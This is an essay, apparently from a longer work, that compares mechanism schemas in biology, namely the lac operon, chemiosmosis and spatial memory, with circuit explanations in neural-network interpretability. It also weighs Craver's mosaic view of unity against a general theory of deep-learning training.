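In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed that the same mechanism controls the enzymes bacteria use to digest lactose and keeps the virus lambda dormant inside bacteria. A regulatory gene produces a repressor, which attaches to a stretch of DNA called the operator and stops the cell from reading the genes next to it. The operator and those genes form an operon. When lactose enters the cell, a molecule made from it binds to the repressor, which then detaches from the operator.

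Experiments with mutant bacteria supported these roles. Bacteria with a broken repressor gene made the enzymes all the time, and a working copy of the gene on a separate piece of DNA restored control, so the repressor had to be able to move through the cell. A broken operator removed control only from the genes on its own piece of DNA.

Replacing lactose with any signal, and the digestive enzymes with the products of any group of genes, turns this explanation into a schema. Jacob and Monod suspected that the repressor was RNA. Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it in 1966 and found that it was a protein, but the schema needed no change because it specified only what the repressor did. The schema also fitted the genes for making the amino acid tryptophan, with the signal's effect reversed. Tryptophan helps its repressor attach, so a bacterium that already has tryptophan stops making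 it.

Monod and Jacob wrote that whatever was true of *E. coli* must also be true of elephants. But the first serious problem for their repressor model came from *E. coli* itself. In the 1960s, Ellis Englesberg and colleagues studied its genes for digesting arabinose, another sugar. If the arabinose regulator were a repressor, bacteria without it would make the enzymes all the time. Instead, they couldn't switch the enzymes on at all. Englesberg concluded that this regulator activates the genes.

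Many biologists resisted the idea of positive control. They could explain the same result with two repressors if the arabinose regulator blocked the second one. Under either explanation, the genes would stay off without the regulator, so biologists couldn't tell the two apart from its loss alone. By the early 1970s, experiments outside living cells supported direct activation.

The lactose operon turned out to have an activator too, a second protein that *E. coli* needs to read these genes at the full rate. The activator works when glucose, the cell's preferred sugar, is scarce. So the 1961 account was incomplete even for the case it came from. A better schema allows a regulatory protein either to raise or to lower the rate at which a cell reads a gene.

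Gene regulation differs more in animals, plants and fungi. Their cells wrap DNA around proteins that tend to keep genes inactive, so activators play a larger part. Several regulators often act on one gene together, sometimes from sites many thousands of bases away, and cells usually read each gene separately rather than in groups. The idea that proteins control genes by binding to particular DNA sequences carried over to these organisms, but the operon as Jacob and Monod described it mostly didn't.

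Jacob and Monod had good reason to expect some kind of regulation in many organisms. As Asimov Press points out, a microbe can respond to a new food more quickly and safely by switching genes on and off than by rewriting its DNA. But this is no reason to expect repressors rather than activators, or genes regulated in groups rather than singly, so the argument supported a very abstract schema and they used it for a more detailed one.

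### Chemiosmosis

When cells use oxygen, a series of proteins called the respiratory chain passes electrons along and releases energy, which the cell uses to make ATP from ADP and phosphate. By the 1950s, biochemists knew that electron transport and ATP production were coupled, but not how. They understood a simpler reaction, in which an energy-rich chemical intermediate links the release of energy to the making of ATP. In 1953, E. C. Slater proposed a similar intermediate for the respiratory chain.

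This was the kind of schema instantiation that Darden recommends, and it went wrong in the way she warns about. The borrowed schema included an intermediate but no membrane. *A possible history of the field*, which draws on interviews with 34 scientists, reports that laboratories repeatedly claimed in the early 1960s to have found the intermediate, and that every claim proved false.

Peter Mitchell, who had been studying how bacteria move phosphate across their membranes, proposed an alternative in 1961. Mitchell (1978), in *David Keilin's Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences*, sets it out as four postulates:

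1. The enzyme that makes ATP sits in a membrane and can run in either direction. It moves protons (hydrogen ions) across the membrane as it works.
2. The respiratory chain, or its light-driven counterpart in photosynthesis, also moves protons across, in the direction that can drive the enzyme to make ATP.
3. Other carriers in the membrane exchange protons for dissolved substances and keep the osmotic pressure stable.
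4. The membrane is closed and lets very few protons leak through.

Mitchell stated the intended scope too, naming the inner membranes of mitochondria, the thylakoid membranes of chloroplasts and the plasma membranes of bacteria. The driving force is

Δ*p* = Δ*ψ* − *Z*ΔpH

where Δ*ψ* is the voltage across the membrane, ΔpH is the difference in pH, and *Z* is about 60 millivolts at 25°C. Suppose that the outside is 150 millivolts more positive than the inside and its pH is lower by 0.5. Then Δ*p* = 150 − 60 × (−0.5) = 180 millivolts. A pH difference of 3 with no voltage gives the same total, so the schema doesn't require any particular mixture of the two.

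The source of the difference also doesn't matter in principle. In 1966, André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe imposed a sudden pH difference on chloroplasts and obtained ATP, a result that *An update of the chemiosmotic theory* lists among the most influential. Mitchell's schema also explained uncouplers, substances that let respiration continue while ATP production stops. Many of them carry ions across the membrane, so they could dissipate the gradient before the enzyme used it.

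Opponents looked for ATP production without a closed membrane, which the fourth postulate rules out. One interviewee remembered a crowded 1972 conference session on such a claim, where the audience was disappointed because the evidence that no membranes remained was weak. Machamer and colleagues describe checking the set-up conditions as a reasonable first response to a failed prediction. That was fair here because researchers could check independently whether the vesicles were closed.

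Mitchell's first guesses about how many protons cross the membrane, and in which direction, were wrong. He revised both after experiments in the 1960s, but the number was still in dispute when he won the Nobel Prize in 1978. He distinguished the physiological level (what the system does) from the biochemical level (how each part does it), and claimed general acceptance only for the first.

Mitchell was wrong about some of the mechanistic details. *Contrasting Approaches to a Biological Problem* (2013) describes a rival proposal from Paul Boyer, in which changes in the shape of proteins drive ATP synthesis. In LON-CAPA's *Peter Mitchell*, a 1992 obituary, the biochemist Antony Crofts judges that the enzyme probably works more as Boyer envisaged. Crofts also considers it a great strength of Mitchell's 1961 paper that it didn't go into too much detail. That seems right, since more detail could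 have made an objection to Mitchell's enzyme mechanism look like an objection to proton gradients.

Agreement on an abstract schema can also hide disagreement about what it means. One scientist in the interviews accepted chemiosmosis but said that Mitchell still had chemical intermediates "in a way". Others thought the old theory was as discredited as phlogiston. The old theory was still right about the simpler reaction Slater had based it on, which makes some ATP without a membrane. Chemiosmosis therefore explains most, but not all, ATP production in cells that use oxygen.

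### Why the swapped parts mattered

The experiment that did most to separate the two theories used parts that had never worked together. One was bacteriorhodopsin, which Oesterhelt and Stoeckenius (1973) described in *Functions of a New Photoreceptor Membrane*. It is the only protein in the purple patches of the membrane of *Halobacterium halobium*, a salt-loving microbe, and it takes up and releases protons when light hits it. In the light, even starved cells maintained a proton gradient, and respiring cells used less oxygen.

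In 1974, Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius put bacteriorhodopsin into artificial vesicles with the ATP-making enzyme from cow-heart mitochondria. The vesicles made ATP in the light but not in the dark.

This combination should have failed if the respiratory chain and the enzyme had to share a chemical intermediate. Bacteriorhodopsin is not part of a respiratory chain, and it comes from a microbe only very distantly related to cows, so there was no reason to expect it to produce the right intermediate or fit against the cow's enzyme. But if the enzyme needs only a proton gradient, any pump that creates one will work.

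Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vesicles would make ATP with probability 0.9 if chemiosmosis is right and 0.02 if a special intermediate is necessary. Observing ATP production in the vesicles then multiplies the odds in favour of chemiosmosis by 45. Observing it in an ordinary mitochondrion leaves the odds unchanged, because both theories predict it equally well.

Swapping parts between organisms also tests whether the details a schema omits matter. Two parts from the same organism evolved together, so any of their details might be essential to how they work together. Parts from distantly related organisms have far fewer details in common, so if they still work together, the details that differ can't be necessary.

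One such detail was the direction the enzyme faced. Macmillan's *Testing the chemiosmotic hypothesis* notes that it was the reverse of the direction in a mitochondrion. The pump moved protons into the vesicle, and they flowed out through the enzyme. So the schema has to specify how the pump and the enzyme face relative to each other, but not whether protons are pumped in or out. This also helps explain why Mitchell could correct the direction of pumping without giving up the theory.

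Later researchers replaced the biological pump with a light-driven chemical cycle. *Light-driven production of ATP catalysed by F0F1-ATP synthase* (1998) describes an artificial membrane in which this cycle moves the protons. This system also made ATP, and uncouplers interfered with the process, as expected if the proton gradient drove ATP synthesis.

Still, a successful swap shows only that a mechanism can work, and other evidence is needed to show that organisms use it. In 1987, Mickey Hu and Norman Davidson reported that the *E. coli* lactose repressor could control genes in mammalian cells if those genes carried the bacterial operator, but mammals don't regulate their own genes with lactose operons. Mitchell's claim about scope therefore also depended on the measurements in mitochondria, chloroplasts and bacteria.

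### What circuit schemas have so far

In all three cases, the lasting claim was about what one stage supplies to the next, whether a sequence, a change in how often the cell reads a gene, or a proton gradient. The induction schema makes a similar claim, that the earlier head supplies a record of the preceding token, which researchers can erase. The indirect object schema is less precise, because different wordings and name orders seem to involve different signals.

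Researchers can overstate explanations of networks in much the same ways as biological ones. Treating GPT-2's route from previous-token heads through induction heads as the only one is the same mistake as reading Watson's diagram as universal. Pythia 1B relied on previous-token heads in the indirect object task, with little contribution from induction heads. Jacob and Monod assumed that regulators repress, much as a researcher might assume that a head that lowers a name's score always works against the right answer. Such heads do work against it in GPT-2, but in some Pythia models they contribute to it. A researcher who finds the same role in two networks can still be wrong about how each component performs it, as Mitchell was about the enzyme.

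Few circuit schemas include a prohibition like Crick's. The closest example is the requirement that the two heads of an induction circuit be in different layers. This holds for every transformer with the standard design, and one counterexample would refute it. But it follows from how engineers build transformers, and nobody has an equally firm prohibition about what training can produce.

There is also little evidence from distant systems. The Chinese version of GPT-2 and Mamba are useful cases, but researchers tested different schemas in them. Chemiosmosis, by contrast, had support from mitochondria, chloroplasts and bacteria before most biochemists accepted it.

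### A swap experiment for networks

Model stitching is the existing method closest to Racker and Stoeckenius's experiment. Researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers through a small trained adapter, leaving both networks unchanged. If the combined network performs well, the first network's early layers probably supply information that the second network's later layers can use.

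The adapter is the main difference from the vesicles. The pump and the enzyme didn't need one, because a proton from *Halobacterium* is the same as a proton from a cow. Separately trained networks have no such shared internal signal. The direction that represents "red" in one network may represent something else, or nothing, in another. Two language models can exchange text, but one can read the other's text without having the same circuits.

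Even a linear adapter between two networks that use 768 numbers at each position has 768 × 768 = 589,824 adjustable weights. If researchers train it on the task itself, it may learn part of the task, much as a flexible alignment map can itself implement the algorithm it is supposed to find. Suppose this makes success 60% likely even when the two networks use different mechanisms. If success is 90% likely when they share a mechanism, as before, then a success multiplies the odds that they share one by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

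When stitching replaces half a network, success also doesn't show which circuit produced it. Two experiments mentioned earlier are closer to swapping single parts. Prakash and colleagues moved activity between Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions without an adapter, but because those versions were derived from Llama-7B, the result provides little evidence about unrelated networks. Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions on whole blocks between separately trained networks, but only in a small experiment.

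A better counterpart would swap one stage of the induction circuit between two unrelated language models:

1. Fit a linear adapter on ordinary text, so that it predicts the second model's activity from the first model's. Leave out repeated sequences and a set of test words.
2. Give both models a text in which one of the test words appears twice.
3. Erase the second model's own record of that word at the position after its first appearance. Check that its induction head stops attending there.
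4. Insert the first model's record, translated by the adapter. The head should attend to that position again, and the logit of the token there should rise.
5. Insert the translated record at a different position. The head's attention should move with it.
6. Repeat the test with an untrained first model and a newly fitted adapter. This should fail, as the vesicles did in the dark.

It would be easiest to start with two transformers, but a transformer and Mamba would be more informative. Mamba stores the pair of tokens one position later than a transformer does, so the experimenter would have to shift the record by one position as well as translate it. This is no more an objection than the reversed enzyme was, provided the experimenter decides on the shift before running the test.

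## Combining schemas across levels, or seeking one unifying theory

Theories in biology usually contain several schemas, so a researcher with a few well-tested circuit schemas still has to work out how to join them. One way is to fit findings about behaviour, circuits and training into one account of a mechanism, as neuroscientists have tried to do for memory. Another is to look for a few general principles from which the circuits would follow.

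Craver calls combining schemas across levels "mosaic unity". According to Metapsychology's review of his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, he thinks neuroscience becomes unified when researchers in different subfields use one another's findings to narrow the possible explanations. He doesn't expect them to share one method or derive every explanation from molecules.

### Spatial memory as a mosaic

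Craver's example is spatial memory. In a common test, a rat swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden below the surface, and over several trials it learns to swim straight there. On the usual account, the rat relies on a map in the hippocampus, where certain cells fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. The map depends on the strengthening of synapses between hippocampal cells, known as long-term potentiation. That strengthening begins when NMDA receptors, a type of channel protein, let calcium into the receiving cell.

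A finding about one of these levels can rule out an account of another:

| Finding | Account it rules out |
|---|---|
| Rats released from a new side of the pool still head for the platform | The rat has only stored a fixed series of movements |
| Rats remember the place for days, but NMDA receptors close again within about a second | The open receptors themselves store the memory |
| NMDA receptors let calcium in only if transmitter binds and the receiving cell is already depolarized | At these synapses, activity in the sending cell is enough to cause strengthening |

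In 1986, Richard Morris and colleagues reported that rats were poor at learning a platform's position in a water maze when a drug blocked their NMDA receptors. In 1995, two groups found that rats with earlier practice in a water maze could learn a platform's position despite such a drug. This finding counts against the claim that rats need these receptors to learn every new place. So results about behaviour can limit claims about molecules, as well as the reverse.

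Craver (2002), in *Interlevel experiments and multilevel mechanisms in the neuroscience of memory*, sorts the experiments that link levels into three kinds. In activation experiments, researchers give the animal a task and record what a part does. In interference experiments, they disable the part and watch the animal. In additive experiments, they boost the part. For example, geneticists made mice produce more of one NMDA receptor subunit, and the mice learned better.

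Interpretability researchers have methods of all three kinds. Together, the three are better evidence than any one alone, because recording can pick up a by-product and disabling a part can do general damage.

### Reduction and unification

*Levels of Organization* describes an older ideal, which the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam defended in 1958 as a working hypothesis. They arranged the sciences by subject matter, from elementary particles up to social groups. Each science would eventually reduce to the one below it, until physics covered everything. Reducing a theory here means deriving it from a lower-level theory, using statements that connect the terms of the two.

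Psychologists' findings about mazes would then follow from cell biology, and cell biology from chemistry. In *Beyond reduction*, Craver argues that fields instead integrate their research by adding constraints to a shared description of a mechanism. The 1995 experiments fit his view better, because researchers used the behavioural results to correct the claim about molecules.

Deriving a behaviour is also not enough to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if some by-product of a mechanism always accompanies a behaviour, one can derive the behaviour from the by-product without explaining it.

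In the 1980s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that scientists explain and unify phenomena by deriving many conclusions from a few argument patterns. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. One pattern in genetics starts from the parents' genes, lists the combinations they can pass on, and derives the expected proportions among the offspring. On his account, science becomes more unified as fewer patterns yield more conclusions, provided that the patterns are strict. A pattern such as "whatever happens was bound to happen" is too loose to explain anything, because it fits every case.

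Kitcher's argument patterns and mechanism schemas both have blanks to fill, but the steps of a pattern are inferences, while the arrows in a schema stand for activities. A mechanist would keep separate schemas for two viruses that copy themselves differently, even if one argument pattern could cover both.

### Objections to the mosaic

Craver's account defines levels only as a relation between a mechanism and its working parts, so it doesn't determine whether an NMDA receptor is at the same level as a liver enzyme. Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, objects that the account gives no plausible criterion for when two things are at the same level, and recommends talking about composition and scale instead. *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* explores dropping the word "level" in all but its narrowest uses.

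For Craver (2015), two things are at the same level only in the sense that they are not at different levels. People can still group things by size, or by the instruments that detect them, but that is a different sense of "level". This view accepts much of what the critics argue, but it does little to weaken the mosaic. The receptor findings limit accounts of memory because the receptor is part of the mechanism, whatever we call that relation.

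According to *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, if a part's function depends on the researcher's perspective, the levels do too. GPT-2's induction heads, for example, belong to one mechanism for continuing repeated text and another for identifying indirect objects. This would be a problem for anyone who wanted a single hierarchy for the whole network, but not for a mosaic, which can cover one phenomenon at a time.

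In later work, Bechtel and Leonardo Bich argue that control in living things is often heterarchical, meaning that several mechanisms control the same process and none controls all the others. For example, nerves and hormones both change heart rate. This kind of control is hard to describe as a stack of levels.

A whole need not control its parts, and Craver allows findings to constrain each other within a level as well as between levels. In GPT-2, for example, the Name Mover and Negative Name Mover heads push the same logit in opposite directions. Researchers can include both in one account without deciding which controls the other.

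The mosaic view may also set too low a standard for unity, because if any set of results about one phenomenon counts as a mosaic, then a mosaic is only a list. Some philosophers prefer to look for unity in computations that recur throughout the brain, such as normalization, in which a cell's response is roughly its own input divided by the combined input of its neighbours. Such patterns are worth identifying where they exist, and a mosaic can include them.

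*Integrating cognitive (neuro)science using mechanisms* treats integration as satisfying constraints between scientists' representations of a mechanism, which requires more than listing them. Two models can each fit their own data and still conflict, in which case researchers have to revise one or treat part of it as an idealization.

### Levels for a neural network

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. For example, knowing that a cash register adds doesn't tell us whether it uses decimal or binary numbers, but finding only on–off switches inside makes binary more likely.

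For trained networks, it helps to separate the weights from the circuit and to add training:

| Level | Question about the induction circuit | Relation to the other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Does the network continue repeated text? | What the rest should explain |
| Algorithm | Does it find the earlier match and copy what followed? | An abstract description of what the circuit does |
| Circuit | Which heads record, match and copy? | The working parts |
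| Weights | Which numbers make the query match the record? | Parts of the heads |
| Training | How did the weights get these values? | The causal history of the circuit |

Only some of these are levels in Craver's sense. A weight is part of a head, but an algorithm isn't part of a behaviour, and training ends before anyone uses the network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an explanation by causal history etiological and an explanation by working parts constitutive. Repetition in training text may help explain why GPT-2 has induction heads, but it doesn't explain how those heads predict "fox" after the second "red".

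### Constraints between training and circuits

Networks that learn modular addition often memorize their training examples first and only much later get unseen pairs right, a delay known as grokking. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues argued that the addition circuit forms largely because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On this account, the penalty gradually favours a circuit that solves the task with smaller weights than memorization needs.

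Hwang and Park trained a two-layer MLP on modular addition without weight decay, and it still reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. They conclude that weight decay isn't necessary for generalization. In their view, a network memorizes the examples, then learns the symmetries of the task, and finally arranges its embeddings in a simple shape. Weight decay matters mostly in the last stage.

This result rules out weight decay as a requirement for generalizing. It leaves open whether the same circuit forms without weight decay, because perfect accuracy doesn't show which circuit produced it. The test would also be harder with less training data. The network trained on 80% of all pairs. If those pairs were chosen at random, it had already seen *b* + *a* for about 80% of the unseen sums *a* + *b*, so a network that learned only that order doesn't matter could get nearly 80% of the test right,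 though reaching 100% takes more than that.

The induction circuit has better evidence of this kind. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that small transformers with two or more layers abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text, at about the time induction heads formed. One-layer transformers showed no abrupt improvement. The researchers then changed the architecture so that a head's keys could include the preceding token, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer transformers also improved abruptly, and two-layer ones did so earlier than before.

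Here a description of a circuit correctly predicted how a change in design would affect training and behaviour. If the one-layer networks had still failed, that would have been evidence against the description. It is less clear how far the finding extends, because researchers disagree, as Trott notes, about how directly induction heads contribute to learning from context in general.

The indirect object circuit seems to have nothing comparable. No finding about training has ruled out a candidate algorithm for the task, and nothing known about training predicts whether heads that lower a name's score will help with the task, as in some Pythia models, or hinder it, as in GPT-2.

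### A general theory of deep learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, argues that a general theory is emerging and proposes to call it "learning mechanics". The theory would predict measurable quantities from the architecture, the data and the rule that updates the weights. Most of these quantities would be totals or averages, such as the network's loss (its average error), rather than the roles of particular heads. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

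Its clearest results about **training dynamics** come from networks simple enough to solve exactly. Take a two-layer network without any nonlinear function. With suitable data and starting weights, each independent pattern in the data grows in strength, *a*, according to

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where *s* is the final strength. Suppose that two patterns both start at 0.01, and that their final strengths are 4 and 1. Solving the equation shows that the stronger one is half-learned at time 0.75 and the weaker one at 2.30. When the stronger pattern is half-learned, the weaker one has reached only about 4% of its final strength.

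The patterns therefore seem to appear suddenly and in order of strength, although the rule never changes. The previous-token heads in Pythia also appeared suddenly. The equation doesn't apply to attention heads, but it shows that an abrupt change can happen without a special cause.

**Scaling laws** describe how the loss falls as networks grow. Over a wide range of sizes, the loss is roughly proportional to *N*^(−*α*), where *N* is the number of weights. If *α* is 0.1, a network ten times as large has a loss about 21% lower, since 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79. Similar laws hold for the amounts of data and computation. The paper lists several proposed explanations and says that none can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

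**Symmetry** here means a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same. An attention head scores a match between a query and a key by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. The query (1, 0) and the key (1, 1) give a score of 1. Rotating both by 90° produces (0, 1) and (−1, 1), which also give a score of 1. A circuit schema should therefore not specify the directions of a head's queries and keys. Symmetries like this one also keep certain combinations of weights constant during an idealized, continuous form of training.

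The theory could also explain universality. The paper cites a 2025 proof by Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang that training pushes deep linear networks towards similar representations. Nobody has a comparable proof for language models. The paper acknowledges that exact solutions exist mainly for networks that are linear in some respect and that no unified framework covers deep nonlinear ones, so the case for learning mechanics is partly a prediction about future results.

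### What each would explain

A finished theory of training could explain why induction circuits form, why they form abruptly, and which architectures and datasets would prevent them. A mosaic built only from findings about trained networks couldn't explain this, however well its pieces fit together, because those networks already have the circuit. Theorists have begun to study how induction heads arise in simplified settings. The paper expresses the hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what evolution does for biology.

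But a theory of averages may not distinguish mechanisms. Networks can all do modular addition almost perfectly, even if the strength of their signal depends on *a* − *b* in only some of them. A theory that predicted only loss couldn't predict the effect of patching a single frequency, or reveal that a pattern of activity represents a repeated name. The paper acknowledges that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

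If theorists derived the induction circuit from the equations of training, the result would look like the reduction that Oppenheim and Putnam hoped for, but it would explain how the circuit formed. Someone who wanted to stop GPT-2 from repeating a passage would still need to know which heads were involved and what information they passed to each other, just as surgeons need to know how heart valves work even though evolution explains why animals have hearts.

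The two approaches compete for researchers' time more than they contradict each other. A result about training can become part of a mosaic, as Hwang and Park's did. Kitcher's ideal fits learning mechanics better than it fits current interpretability, because researchers in learning mechanics aim to apply a few equations to many networks.

### From design to mechanism

Trott suggests that progress on generalization will mean mapping the design properties of models to their behaviours and mechanisms. A few of these links are already known. A torus forms when an MLP for modular addition gets its two embeddings side by side, and an induction circuit normally needs two layers of attention.

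A theory of training could connect the two approaches by explaining why a given design leads to the mechanisms that interpretability research identifies. Trott's test of success is whether models can be classified in a way that predicts which pairs will share a mechanism, and in which respects.

Without a theory, filling in the map would take many networks. Three architectures, three datasets, three sizes and nine random seeds already make 243. Trott also points out that the available models aren't a representative sample, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. Size, data and architecture often change together from one model to the next, so it is hard to tell which of them affected the mechanism.

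In an ordinary transformer, the best learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) falls as the network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale the weights and updates so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers find it on a small network and use it on a large one. With a similar rule for circuits, researchers could predict which features of a small network's circuit should survive an increase in width and which should change.

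### Telling a mosaic from a pile of cases

A collection of findings about networks deserves to be called a mosaic if it meets the following conditions:

1. The findings concern one phenomenon, either in the same network or in networks that researchers have reason to think share the mechanism.
2. Researchers have stated how the findings are related. One may describe a part of what another describes, or describe the same process more abstractly, or give its history.
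3. At least one finding has counted against an account at another level. Suppose there are three candidate algorithms and four candidate circuits, and an experiment excludes two of the circuits. In a pile, all three algorithms remain as likely as before. If each remaining circuit can carry out only one algorithm, at least one algorithm has gone too.
4. The findings come from methods that go wrong in different ways, so that a single mistake couldn't have produced them all.
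5. Together, the findings predict something that none of them predicts alone. The description of the induction circuit didn't mention altered keys, but combined with the new architecture it predicted that one layer would be enough.
6. When two findings conflict, researchers revise one of them, narrow its scope, or record which part is an idealization.
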